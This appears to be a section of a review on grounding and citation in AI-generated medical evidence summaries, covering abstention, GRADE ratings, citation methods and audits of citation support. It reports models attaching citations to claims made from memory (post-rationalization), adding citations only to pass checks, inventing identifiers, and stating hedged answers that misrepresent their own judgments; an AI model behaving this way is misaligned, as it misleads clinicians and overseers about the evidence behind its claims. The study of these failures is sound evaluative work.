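In other medical tests, models also don't abstain as a careful doctor would. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removes crucial details from multiple-choice questions and reports that the option to abstain did not always make larger models such as GPT-4.1 less certain. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and models graded answers and could abstain. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but only some of the models did.

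### Sufficient text and evidence certainty

A passage can fully answer a question and still be weak evidence for that answer. *PubMed Reasoner* answered "Yes" when asked whether school nutrition programmes improve children's weight, citing a single study that followed children in southern Taiwan for three years and compared them with regional trends. The text is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because it contains a plausible answer. But the study had no randomised control group, so something other than the programme may have caused the difference, and the result may not apply elsewhere.

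Reviewers express this kind of doubt as a rating of evidence certainty. The usual system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels:

| Rating | How reviewers see the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but may differ substantially |
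| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, results that disagree, patients or outcomes that differ from those in the question, too little data for a precise estimate, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

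GRADE applies to all the studies of one outcome together. A system that stops after five papers can't assign a proper rating, because it can't tell whether the remaining studies disagree or whether some are missing. It can still report facts that bear on the rating, such as the number of studies, their designs and how many patients took part.

Asking a model to rate the strength of the evidence doesn't seem to work, at least with open models. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 20,611 clinical claims with grades on a four-level scale and tested 22 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical method could partly recover the correct grade from the models' internal activity, with a median score of 71.8 where chance is 50, so the models carry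 some information about the strength of the evidence that their stated grades don't reflect. Until that changes, a summary that prints a model's own "moderate certainty" could be worse than one with no rating, because readers may wrongly assume that the evidence has been appraised.

### No evidence found and evidence of no effect

"There is no evidence that drug X reduces admissions" can mean that nobody has studied the question, or that large trials found no reduction. A sufficiency check should make the system abstain if there are no trials, but let it answer if large trials found no reduction. The system's wording also has to make clear which situation applies. The results in this table are invented.

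| What the search found | What the summary can state |
|---|---|
| No trials of drug X that measured admissions | The search found no trials, with the database, query and date |
| One small trial with 20% fewer admissions (95% confidence interval from 45% fewer to 16% more) | The effect is uncertain, and the trial is compatible with a large benefit or some harm |
| Several large trials with 1% fewer admissions (95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 3% more) | Drug X makes little or no difference to admissions |

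The small trial is the easiest to misreport. Its result isn't statistically significant, because its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, and a model may turn "no significant reduction" into "does not reduce". *PubMed Reasoner* may have made this error when asked whether less screen time improves body mass index (BMI) in obese children. It answered "No", citing a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials with 1,894 participants, in which the programmes cut screen use but did not significantly improve BMI. The "No" is justified if the confidence interval rules out any improvement large enough to matter, but the response doesn't give the interval. A yes-or-no format makes the problem worse because it doesn't allow "uncertain" as an answer.

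A system can also abstain for purely technical reasons. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* distinguishes cases where the judging model abstains from cases where a validation rule overrides its verdict, since both appear as "insufficient evidence". A medical system should make the same distinction. If the software withheld a draft because of a malformed citation, a reader who sees only "insufficient evidence" may conclude that the research doesn't exist.

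### Questions that nobody has answered

For some questions, even a perfect search can't find sufficient evidence. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions to see what agents do with them. The agents can search PubMed, trial registries and other biomedical databases for up to ten rounds. As there are no correct answers to compare with, a model writes a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question in advance. Each criterion has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. A judging model later gives it a verdict *v* of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met), and the score is the weighted average:

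score = Σ *w* × *v* / Σ *w*

An agent "solves" a question if it scores at least 0.5. The next table uses Jeong's checklist for the question of whether treatments that target the glymphatic system, the brain's waste clearance pathway, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. One of the two invented answers confidently claims that the treatments work, while the other only explains what is unknown.

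| Criterion | Weight | Confident answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions better sleep or certain sleep drugs as possible treatments | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions the protein AQP4 as a target | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that no such treatment has entered Alzheimer's trials | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Acknowledges that better clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cites real preclinical studies | 2 | 2 | 0 |
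| Doesn't claim that the treatments are proven | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Doesn't invent trial results or citations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 11 |

The cautious answer scores 0.61 and the confident one exactly 0.50, so both count as solved. The checklist gives points for admitting gaps in the evidence, but an agent can still pass while claiming that an unproven treatment works, so the solve rate doesn't measure how often agents correctly abstain.

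Gemini 3 Pro solved 28.8% of the 423 hardest questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 37.8% and GPT-5.5 solved 59.6%. Jeong chose these questions because three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) had failed them, so the rates would be higher on a typical set of open questions. Fixed checklists raised the correlation between two judging models' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. No medical experts have checked the scores yet.

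Some agents were more likely to skip searching when the questions were hard. On a set of research priorities from medical bodies and expert panels, GLM-5.1 made no tool calls for 65% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4 made none for 62%, up from 21% and 31% on a broader set. In those cases, they either declined to answer or answered from memory. Qwen3.6 made no tool calls for about 20% of the questions in both sets. These figures cover only the open-weight models, so they don't show whether the three frontier agents did the same.

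Searching didn't help much. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% of the hardest questions with its tools switched off, only 4 percentage points less than with them on, and the difference could be due to chance. GLM-5.1 did slightly better without tools. With tools, GLM-5.1 earned just 5.5% of the available credit for acknowledging what is unknown, though the questions were selected partly because it had failed them. Checking only whether the system searched would miss this problem.

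### Correct judgments and vague answers

A system can also judge the evidence correctly but fail to tell the reader. In November 2026, Zyskind tested six frontier systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training (*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, 2026). The search excluded those papers, so the right answer was that nobody had studied the question yet. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. In most of the other answers, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having covered most of it.

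The gap between judgments and ordinary answers was at least 30 points in all six systems. In a wider test of 22 models, the more capable models made better judgments but had larger gaps. The questions came from research on language models, so the numbers may differ in medicine. But the cause is likely to be present there too, because the systems hedged mainly when the search had found a closely related paper, and medical searches often return such papers. When Zyskind replaced the closely related paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%.

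When all the systems received the same papers and were asked to state their judgment first, they plainly stated that the question was open 63% of the time, up from 52%. The gain was small because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered. Using a template to present the judgment, instead of leaving the wording to the model, worked better. The template printed the separate yes-or-no judgment, followed by what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and this raised GPT-6-Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. In a medical system, software could likewise print the result of the sufficiency check above the summary, along with the parts of the question that the evidence doesn't cover.

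## How are citations attached to claims and made compulsory?

Once a system has enough evidence, it has to connect each claim to a source. Most systems do this while writing the answer or after finishing it, though a few assign the sources before they start writing.

### Citing numbered passages while writing

In the usual method, the prompt contains numbered passages, and the model writes a number such as "[2]" after each sentence. Software then replaces the number with the full reference. The model doesn't generate the title or PMID, so it can't get them wrong, but it can still write the wrong number or leave it out.

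Models differ greatly in how well they follow a written citation rule. *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025*, by Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues, describes their entries in a contest in which systems answer biomedical questions in up to 250 words and cite PubMed papers for each sentence. Two entries used the same search and the same prompt, which included the rule "Each sentence MUST cite between 1 and 3 references". Citation coverage was 48.4% with Llama-3-8B and 98.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size. Fine-tuning Llama on the previous year's contest data raised its citation support rate from 66.8% to 77.8%, but coverage fell slightly, to 44.7%.

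### One worked example in the GE HealthCare system

Showing a model an example of a cited answer can work better than giving it a rule. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at GE HealthCare for the same contest, which gives GPT-4o ten PubMed abstracts. In an early version without an example, only 50.6% of the sentences carried a citation. The final version's prompt included one sample answer, about iron levels in COVID-19, with citations throughout, and the share rose to 100% across 30 test topics.

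The final version also ranked papers by the user's background and concerns instead of by the question alone, so the example may not account for all of the increase in citations. It probably accounts for most of it, because a different set of papers is unlikely to make a model cite more often.

Answers can be poor even when 100% of their sentences have citations. The team's first version, built on the older Llama-2-7B, also had a citation in every sentence, including "There are several reasons why genetically modified food is bad". Without the example, GPT-4o answered the same question more carefully, writing that current evidence doesn't support the claim that such foods are inherently bad, but it gave no citation.

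In the contest's automatic scoring, the final system's coverage was 98.8%, the third highest among 50 entries. The GE HealthCare entry that human assessors rated had lower coverage, at 73.6%. The assessors found its answers acceptable on 24 of 30 topics, the lowest result among the 17 entries they rated.

### Finding sources after the text is written

A system can instead write the answer without citations and add them afterwards. *Multi-System Biomedical QA with Post-Hoc Sentence Attribution for TREC BioGen* (Gurushankar Saisudha and Bergler) describes four systems entered in the contest that work this way. One model writes an answer from the retrieved papers, and another then chooses up to three of those papers to support each sentence. Coverage ranged from 92% to 96%, and the citation support rate from 80% to 94%.

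In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found across four datasets that adding citations after writing gave higher coverage, while citing during writing gave more precise citations. Retrieval quality mattered most in both cases.

### MedCite: citing in two passes

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, combine the two approaches:

1. The system searches PubMed and gives the results to the model.
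2. The model writes an answer and cites the retrieved papers.
3. The system searches PubMed again for each statement in the answer, by keyword and then by vector similarity.
4. The model chooses which of the new papers support the statement.
5. The system merges the two sets of citations and removes duplicates.

They compared this with citing only while writing and with having the model answer from memory before the system looked for papers. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on two sets of biomedical questions. A statement counts as supported only if its citations together support all of it, but a citation counts as useful even if it supports only part of the statement.

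| Question set and method | Correct answers | Supported statements | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| BioASQ, after writing from memory | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| BioASQ, MedCite | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| PubMedQA, while writing | 75.6% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| PubMedQA, after writing from memory | 50.6% | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| PubMedQA, MedCite | 75.6% | 84.5% | 89.4% |

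When GPT-4o answered PubMedQA questions from memory, about half of its final answers were wrong, yet the citations added afterwards fully supported three-quarters of its statements. A system can find good sources for true background statements that don't answer the question, or that lead to a wrong conclusion. MedCite avoids much of this problem by having the model read papers before it answers.

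The second search matters because the papers that helped the model answer aren't always the best support for a particular sentence. With Llama-3-8B, citations chosen from the papers already retrieved fully supported 54.7% of statements, and searching again for each statement raised this to 65.8%. But merging can add weak citations. With UltraMedical, a small medical model, 62.2% of citations on BioASQ were useful when they were added afterwards, compared with 45.4% for MedCite.

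Keyword search found supporting citations for 77.5% of statements, compared with 65.9% for vector search, although Xie and colleagues found vector search better for finding studies to include in a review. A citation has to match the exact subject of a sentence. For a statement about chlorotoxin, vector search returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin.

These results come from models released in 2024, and language models did the scoring. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages.

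### Pointing to the exact words

A citation to a whole paper leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. Span-level citation adds a quotation from the source. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, require a document identifier and a word-for-word quote after every claim, and they test three ways to get them:

- **Prompting** simply instructs the model to supply both.
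- **Constrained decoding** controls the output as the model writes. When the model reaches a quote, the software allows only words that continue a passage in the document. If the output still fails, the system tries again up to three times and then declines to answer.
- **Alignment afterwards** lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quote with the most similar passage in the cited document. The two must have a word overlap of at least 0.7, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both.

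The next table gives F1 scores out of 100 on BioASQ for finding the right document and the right passage. F1 penalises both missing sources and wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, document | Qwen3-8B, passage | Gemma-3-12B, document | Gemma-3-12B, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 58.1 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| Constrained decoding | 43.4 | 17.4 | 38.9 | 20.8 |
| Alignment afterwards | 49.3 | 24.2 | 43.4 | 20.9 |

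Both models were better at finding the document than the passage, and no method was best for both. The passage scores may be too low, because they measure each quote against the passages that annotators marked, and another passage might support the claim equally well. The models also tended to cite whatever came first in the prompt, with 81.8% of citations pointing to the first two of the five documents.

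Alignment guarantees a real quote, but the quote may contradict the claim. "Drug X was associated with fewer hospital admissions" and "Drug X was not associated with fewer hospital admissions" share eight of nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.89. If a model misquoted the negative sentence by dropping "not", the software would restore the correct quote but leave the false claim before it unchanged.

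Newer models quote accurately but often quote too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 questions and sections of heart and diabetes guidelines, and asked for a quote after every clinical claim. Software checked each quote against the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotes alone supported the whole claim. When the quotes didn't, the team searched the same sections for better ones.

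| Model | Claims with a real quote | Claims fully supported by the quotes | After the search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quote supported only part of the claim. Its quotes gave at least partial support in 97.7% of cases, and the missing support was usually elsewhere in the text it had been given. A developer could therefore fix many of these citations by finding a longer or additional quote, without changing the answer. The quote check accepts an ellipsis in the middle of a quote, so a model could leave out a qualifier such as "in patients over 75" and still pass.

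### Assigning sources before writing

A model that cites as it writes has to decide what to claim and which papers support it at the same time. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that with *n* documents and *m* claims, there are up to (2^*n* − 1)^*m* ways to assign at least one document to every claim. For five documents and four claims, that is 31⁴, or 923,521.

One system first maps each point the documents can support to the documents that support it. A model then turns each point into a sentence with the citations from the map. If the map is empty, the system abstains. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields including medicine, this method gave a very small model a citation score of 77.3, compared with 51.4 for the best earlier method. Making the map before writing is appealing for a grounding policy because it should keep claims without a source out of the draft.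 But a language model also makes the map, so the map can link a point to a paper that doesn't support it.

### OpenScholar's self-checking loop

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI, presents OpenScholar as an open-source model for summarising scientific literature with citations that readers can verify. Asai, He and colleagues published the underlying paper in *Nature*. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which tests systems that write research summaries, describes how OpenScholar works:

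1. It retrieves passages from a fixed collection of papers and ranks them.
2. It drafts an answer and writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that a topic is missing. If a comment calls for more evidence, it searches again.
3. It revises the draft until it has dealt with every comment.
4. It checks that every statement that needs a citation has adequate support, and adds citations where necessary without removing any text.

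According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar substantially reduced invented citations, and its answers were more helpful than experts' answers about 50% to 70% of the time. Its developers still caution that such systems can't fully automate literature synthesis.

The comments in step 2 can expose a gap in the evidence while the system can still search for more. Step 4 is a weaker form of enforcement because it only adds citations. If no retrieved passage supports a claim, the claim either stays uncited or gets a citation to the closest available paper.

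### Enforcing the rule

Developers can combine several checks, each of which stops different errors.

| Step | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only identifiers that the search returned | Fabricated references and papers cited from memory | Retrieved papers that don't support the claim |
| Fill in the title, authors, journal and year from the database | Invented co-authors and wrong details | A correct description of the wrong paper |
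| Check quotes against the source | Invented quotes | Real quotes that support only part of the claim |
| Delete sentences without a citation | Uncited sentences | Badly cited sentences, and gaps where a caveat used to be |
| Have the model rewrite them | Uncited sentences, if the rewrite succeeds | Citations added only to pass the check |
| Flag them for the reader | Nothing, but the reader gets a warning | The uncited claims |

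The first two steps take little work and should be standard. The model supplies only a passage number or an identifier, and software fills in the rest of the citation. This would have prevented the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found in almost half of the otherwise verifiable references.

Deleting an uncited sentence is riskier than rewriting or flagging it when the sentence qualifies another one. Suppose a summary contains "Drug X cut hospital admissions by 20% [1]. Only patients over 75 benefited." If the software deletes the second sentence because it has no citation, the remaining text is more misleading than the original.

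A system can also reject the whole answer. In tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues, strict rules often produced no answer when the documents contained little explicit evidence to quote. On one set of general questions, about 40% of attempts failed even after retries.

All of these checks depend on what counts as a cited claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model's answer about a character in a novel who is in a coma for three months. The model cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which added nothing, but not for "three months", the answer to the user's question. A program that checks for one citation per sentence would pass this answer.

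### Citations added to claims made from memory

A compulsory citation rule rewards a model for attaching a paper to a claim, even if the paper had nothing to do with it. If the model can answer without the retrieved papers, the easiest way to comply is to write the answer and then cite whichever paper looks closest. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and influenced it. By this definition, citations from a separate search after writing are unfaithful by design. These include the citations from MedCite's second pass, which produced much of its improvement.

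Wallat and colleagues devised the test that Khan and Bhuyan later repeated. It copies a few words from a model's answer into another passage. They ran it on Command R+, a large model built for use with retrieval. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites passages for their meaning shouldn't cite one because the phrase was added. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

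These percentages aren't a general rate of unfaithful citation. On a smaller model, Khan and Bhuyan found a much lower rate for relevant, uncited passages. They also found a problem with counting passages that the model already cited elsewhere, since it had cited all of them before the alteration. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but cited them for the claim in question about 11% to 20% of the time.

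The test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't directly show that the claim came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested for that by changing the facts in the passages. Checking whether the source supports the claim can't detect that it came from memory either, because a post-rationalized citation can pass.

Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better, although the comparison could have missed a difference of less than about 7 percentage points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's citations may also be unfaithful in their own system, and propose making the model identify the supporting sentence before it writes the claim.

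### Does it matter where a claim came from?

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which points to sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which points to the training data that influenced it. Readers of a medical summary mostly need corroboration. A doctor who wants to know whether drug X reduces admissions can rely on the cited trial if it supports the claim, and may not care how the model arrived at that claim. The test by Rashkin and colleagues likewise checks only whether the source supports the statement.

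This reply works well for a single claim that the reader checks, but less well if the reader sees a citation and assumes that the model based the claim on that paper. Wallat and colleagues argue that support is especially hard to judge in fields such as medicine, where the documents are complex, so it matters whether the model used them.

The reply is weakest for an evidence synthesis, where the cited paper may be one of several that disagree. Another task in the 2025 contest gave systems a finished sentence and asked for both supporting and contradicting papers. Sahoo and colleagues report that, under strict human scoring, the eight rated systems had a precision of 13% to 42% for supporting papers but at most 8% for contradicting ones. Some sentences may have had few contradicting papers to find. But Mottin and colleagues suggest that the search method partly explains the low precision,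 because a query made from a claim mostly returns papers that resemble it, and contrary findings may be described in quite different terms. A model that writes "drug X reduces admissions" from memory and then looks for a citation could therefore find the one trial that agrees and miss three that don't.

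## How often do the cited papers support the claims?

In systems that search before they write, nearly every cited paper exists, but many don't support the sentence that cites them. The best evidence comes from a 2025 contest in which experts rated 17 entries on the same 30 questions. The share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 23% to 92% across entries. Other audits give quite different figures, partly because they count different things.

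### Coverage, support and contradiction

A citation can support its sentence, contradict it or do neither. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, use citation coverage and the citation support rate, and add a rate for contradictions:

citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation / all sentences

citation support rate = supporting citations / all citations

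citation contradiction rate = contradicting citations / all citations

Suppose a summary of the trials of drug X has four sentences and six citations.

| Sentence | Supporting citations | Contradicting citations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first two of the four sentences have a supporting citation, so coverage is 50%. The support rate is 4/6 (67%), and the contradiction rate is 1/6 (17%).

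Judging a system requires both rates, because a developer can improve one without improving the summary. Deleting the contradicting citation from sentence 3 raises the support rate to 4/5, or 80%, but leaves the sentence in place with no source. Attaching more papers to every sentence can raise coverage while lowering the support rate, because coverage requires only one of the papers to support the sentence.

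### Expert ratings of 17 entries

The GE HealthCare system competed in the BioGen track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. The track's organisers, from the National Library of Medicine and two US universities, based the 30 questions on requests the public had sent to the Library, such as whether someone with sepsis and extreme thirst needs to go to hospital. The systems could cite any of about 26.8 million PubMed abstracts.

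Experts finished rating 17 entries, including the organisers' baseline. The table shows ten of them. Most entry names include the model that wrote the answers, and some also include the search method.

| Entry | Coverage | Support rate | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 73.8% | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2% | 85.5% | 4.4% |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 87.6% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
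| Dal, Llama 70B | 78.7% | 73.8% | 3.9% |
| HLTCOE, GPT-5 | 74.7% | 70.0% | 5.1% |
| GE HealthCare | 50.1% | 51.7% | 1.3% |
| Baseline, Llama-2-7B | 38.4% | 45.0% | 6.5% |
| Uniud, Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search and reranking | 46.6% | 35.9% | 1.6% |
| Uniud, Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search | 32.9% | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Uniud, Llama-3.1-8B, vector search | 30.8% | 22.6% | 3.2% |

Model size doesn't explain the range, because a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced both the entry with the highest support rate and the one with the lowest. The GPT-5 entry ranked in the middle for citation support, although its answers covered more of the content the experts considered necessary than any other entry's did.

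The search method probably explains some of it. Uniud's three entries used the same model, but the support rate was about 7 points higher with keyword search than with vector search, then rose another 6 or 7 points with reranking. With only 30 questions, differences of that size could easily be chance. Reranking also raised coverage from 32.9% to 46.6%, which is less likely to be chance.

The writing model also affects the support rate. Dal's two entries appear to differ only in the model, and DeepSeek-R1's support rate was 12 points higher than Llama's. In Amsterdam's two entries, the smaller model had the higher support rate but left more sentences without a supporting citation, so a developer who wanted every claim to have a source might reasonably prefer the larger one.

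Many of the citations that didn't support their sentence were to papers on the right topic. In Uniud's reranked entry, about 76% of the references were relevant to the question, but only 36% of the citations supported their sentence. In its vector search entry, only half of the references were relevant.

Bad citations hardly affected whether the experts accepted the answers. Uniud's vector search entry had the lowest support rate, yet the experts found its answers acceptable on 28 of the 30 questions. They also judged 69% of its sentences necessary, the second-highest share of the 17 entries. Even a reader who knew the subject would have had to open the papers to notice the bad citations.

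The experts were much stricter than the contest's automatic scoring. They gave the same GE HealthCare entry a support rate of 51.7%, compared with 94.4% from the automatic scoring. The near-perfect automatic scores that some teams report are therefore no substitute for expert ratings. Contradictions were rare in both sets of ratings, and most failed citations neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

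### Why whole answers fail more often than statements

Someone who relies on a whole summary needs every statement in it to have support. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program called SourceCheckup to measure how often answers meet this standard. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

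An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in detail:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a web page about a medical topic.
2. The model under test gives a short answer and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements. A sentence that gives one rate for men and another for women becomes two.
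4. A program downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every source.

A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it. This is more lenient than checking each citation against its own sentence, since a claim that cites the wrong page still passes if another listed page supports it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models put their links at the end of a paragraph, so it wasn't clear which link belonged to which statement.

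Whole answers fail more often than individual statements because a single unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported. If each of *n* statements independently has probability *p* of being supported, the probability that all of them are supported is *pⁿ*. With ten statements at 90% each, only about 35% of answers would be fully supported. For 90% of ten-statement answers to be fully supported, each statement would need about a 99% chance of being supported.

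Real answers do better than this formula predicts. The table gives the formula's predictions for the five models in the 2024 version, using each model's average number of statements per answer. Only the first model could search the web.

| Model | Statements per answer | Supported statements | Fully supported answers | Predicted by *p*^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 6.2 | 69.4% | 54.3% | 10% |
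| GPT-4 | 4.2 | 42.2% | 22.7% | 3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.8 | 25.2% | 13.7% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.3 | 21.9% | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.6 | 14.3% | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The formula is so far off because unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If a model finds one good page on the subject, that page may support the whole answer, and if the only link is broken, every statement is unsupported. Some of the difference also arises because answers vary in length and short ones are easier to support in full.

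GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them, which explains much of the clustering of its unsupported statements. If those answers were of average length, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements. Among the answers with sources, roughly 87% of the statements would then have been supported and 68% of the answers fully supported. Only 4% of its working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44% to 68% for the models without search.

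So the best-known finding from this work, that about 30% of statements lack support even with search, may be due more to missing citations than to bad ones. That estimate is for the 2024 version, and GPT-4o in the 2025 version may have behaved differently. If it holds, a compulsory citation rule in software would have caught most of the failures, because a program can easily detect an answer with no sources, but it could not have supplied good sources.

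The remaining failures do seem to be real. Doctors reviewed 110 statements that the program had flagged as unsupported, all from GPT-4 with search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. In one of the published examples, the source contradicts the statement.

Results also depended heavily on where the questions came from. With search, GPT-4 fully supported almost 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic patient pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on posts on a Reddit forum. Wu and colleagues point out that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, whereas the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need several kinds of source. A research summary also has to draw on many sources, so the lower figure may be more relevant. However, Reddit users also describe their problems less precisely than a researcher would.

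Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) also assess whole answers in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*. They had a language model judge answers to 2,972 questions that doctors and researchers had sent to the company Atropos Health. An answer gets a green badge if the retrieved text directly answers the question and the answer adds nothing to that text. It gets a yellow badge if the text is only related to the question but the answer still adds nothing to it. Nearly all other answers get a red badge.

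| System | What it searches | Green badges |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | Atropos Health's own studies of patient records and insurance claims | 50.1% |
| System | PubMed | 44.6% |
| Perplexity, on 1,739 of the questions | Academic publications | 21.3% |

These percentages don't measure how often the cited papers support the claims. An answer can lose its green badge because the research doesn't exist, even if every sentence in it matches its source. Under a grounding policy, a yellow answer that states this gap is a good result.

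The comparison between the systems should also be treated with some caution, because Baldwin and colleagues work for Atropos Health, which owns Alexandria. The company built Alexandria from studies made to answer earlier questions from doctors and researchers, and some of those questions may also be in the test. The more useful finding is that, for over 70% of the questions, at least one of the three systems earned a green badge. Many questions that one system seemed unable to answer could therefore be answered from a different collection.

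### Real papers that don't support the claim

Checking only whether a cited paper exists misses most citation errors. Jeong audited 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while working on unsolved biomedical questions with access to PubMed and other databases. Only about 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) didn't lead to a real record. Of the citations that did, 15.9% didn't support the claim.

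In one answer, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and cited PMID 34407296. That PMID belongs to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, so the only error was in the identifier. But a reader who clicked the link would have had to start a new search to confirm the claim.

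Jeong's first pass at the audit overestimated fabrication by more than a factor of ten, because the program counted a record as missing whenever a database temporarily refused the request. Software that blocks unknown PMIDs could make the same mistake and throw out good citations.

GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of each real paper and judged whether the paper supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.7 then did the same.

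| Model | Real citations judged | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support according to Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 also judged its own citations, but it rated them the worst of the three, so favouritism can't explain the ranking. Its exact rate is uncertain because it is based on only 97 citations. GLM-5.1 also invented more identifiers than the others. About 15% of its citations pointed to sources that don't exist, and many of these were clinical trial registration numbers.

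The combined unsupported share of 15.9% mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. If each model counts equally, the share is about 30%. Neither average is much use to a developer, who needs the rate for one particular model.

Whether partial support counts affects the rate more than the choice of judge does, by 47 points compared with about 5. Under the first judge, about 84% of the real citations supported their claims at least partially, but only 37.4% supported them fully. In medicine, "partial" can mean that the trial covered only patients over 75, so it seems unwise to count all such citations as successes.

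The benchmark's reference answers, which a language model wrote, had the same problem. Nearly all of their PMIDs were real, but in a sample of about 360, roughly 74% didn't support the claim. Jeong used these answers only as background when drafting the marking criteria, because using them as an answer key would have penalised models for citing better papers.

Newer commercial models also attach the wrong identifiers. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin, Lee and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The rates didn't differ significantly between heavily and lightly studied topics.

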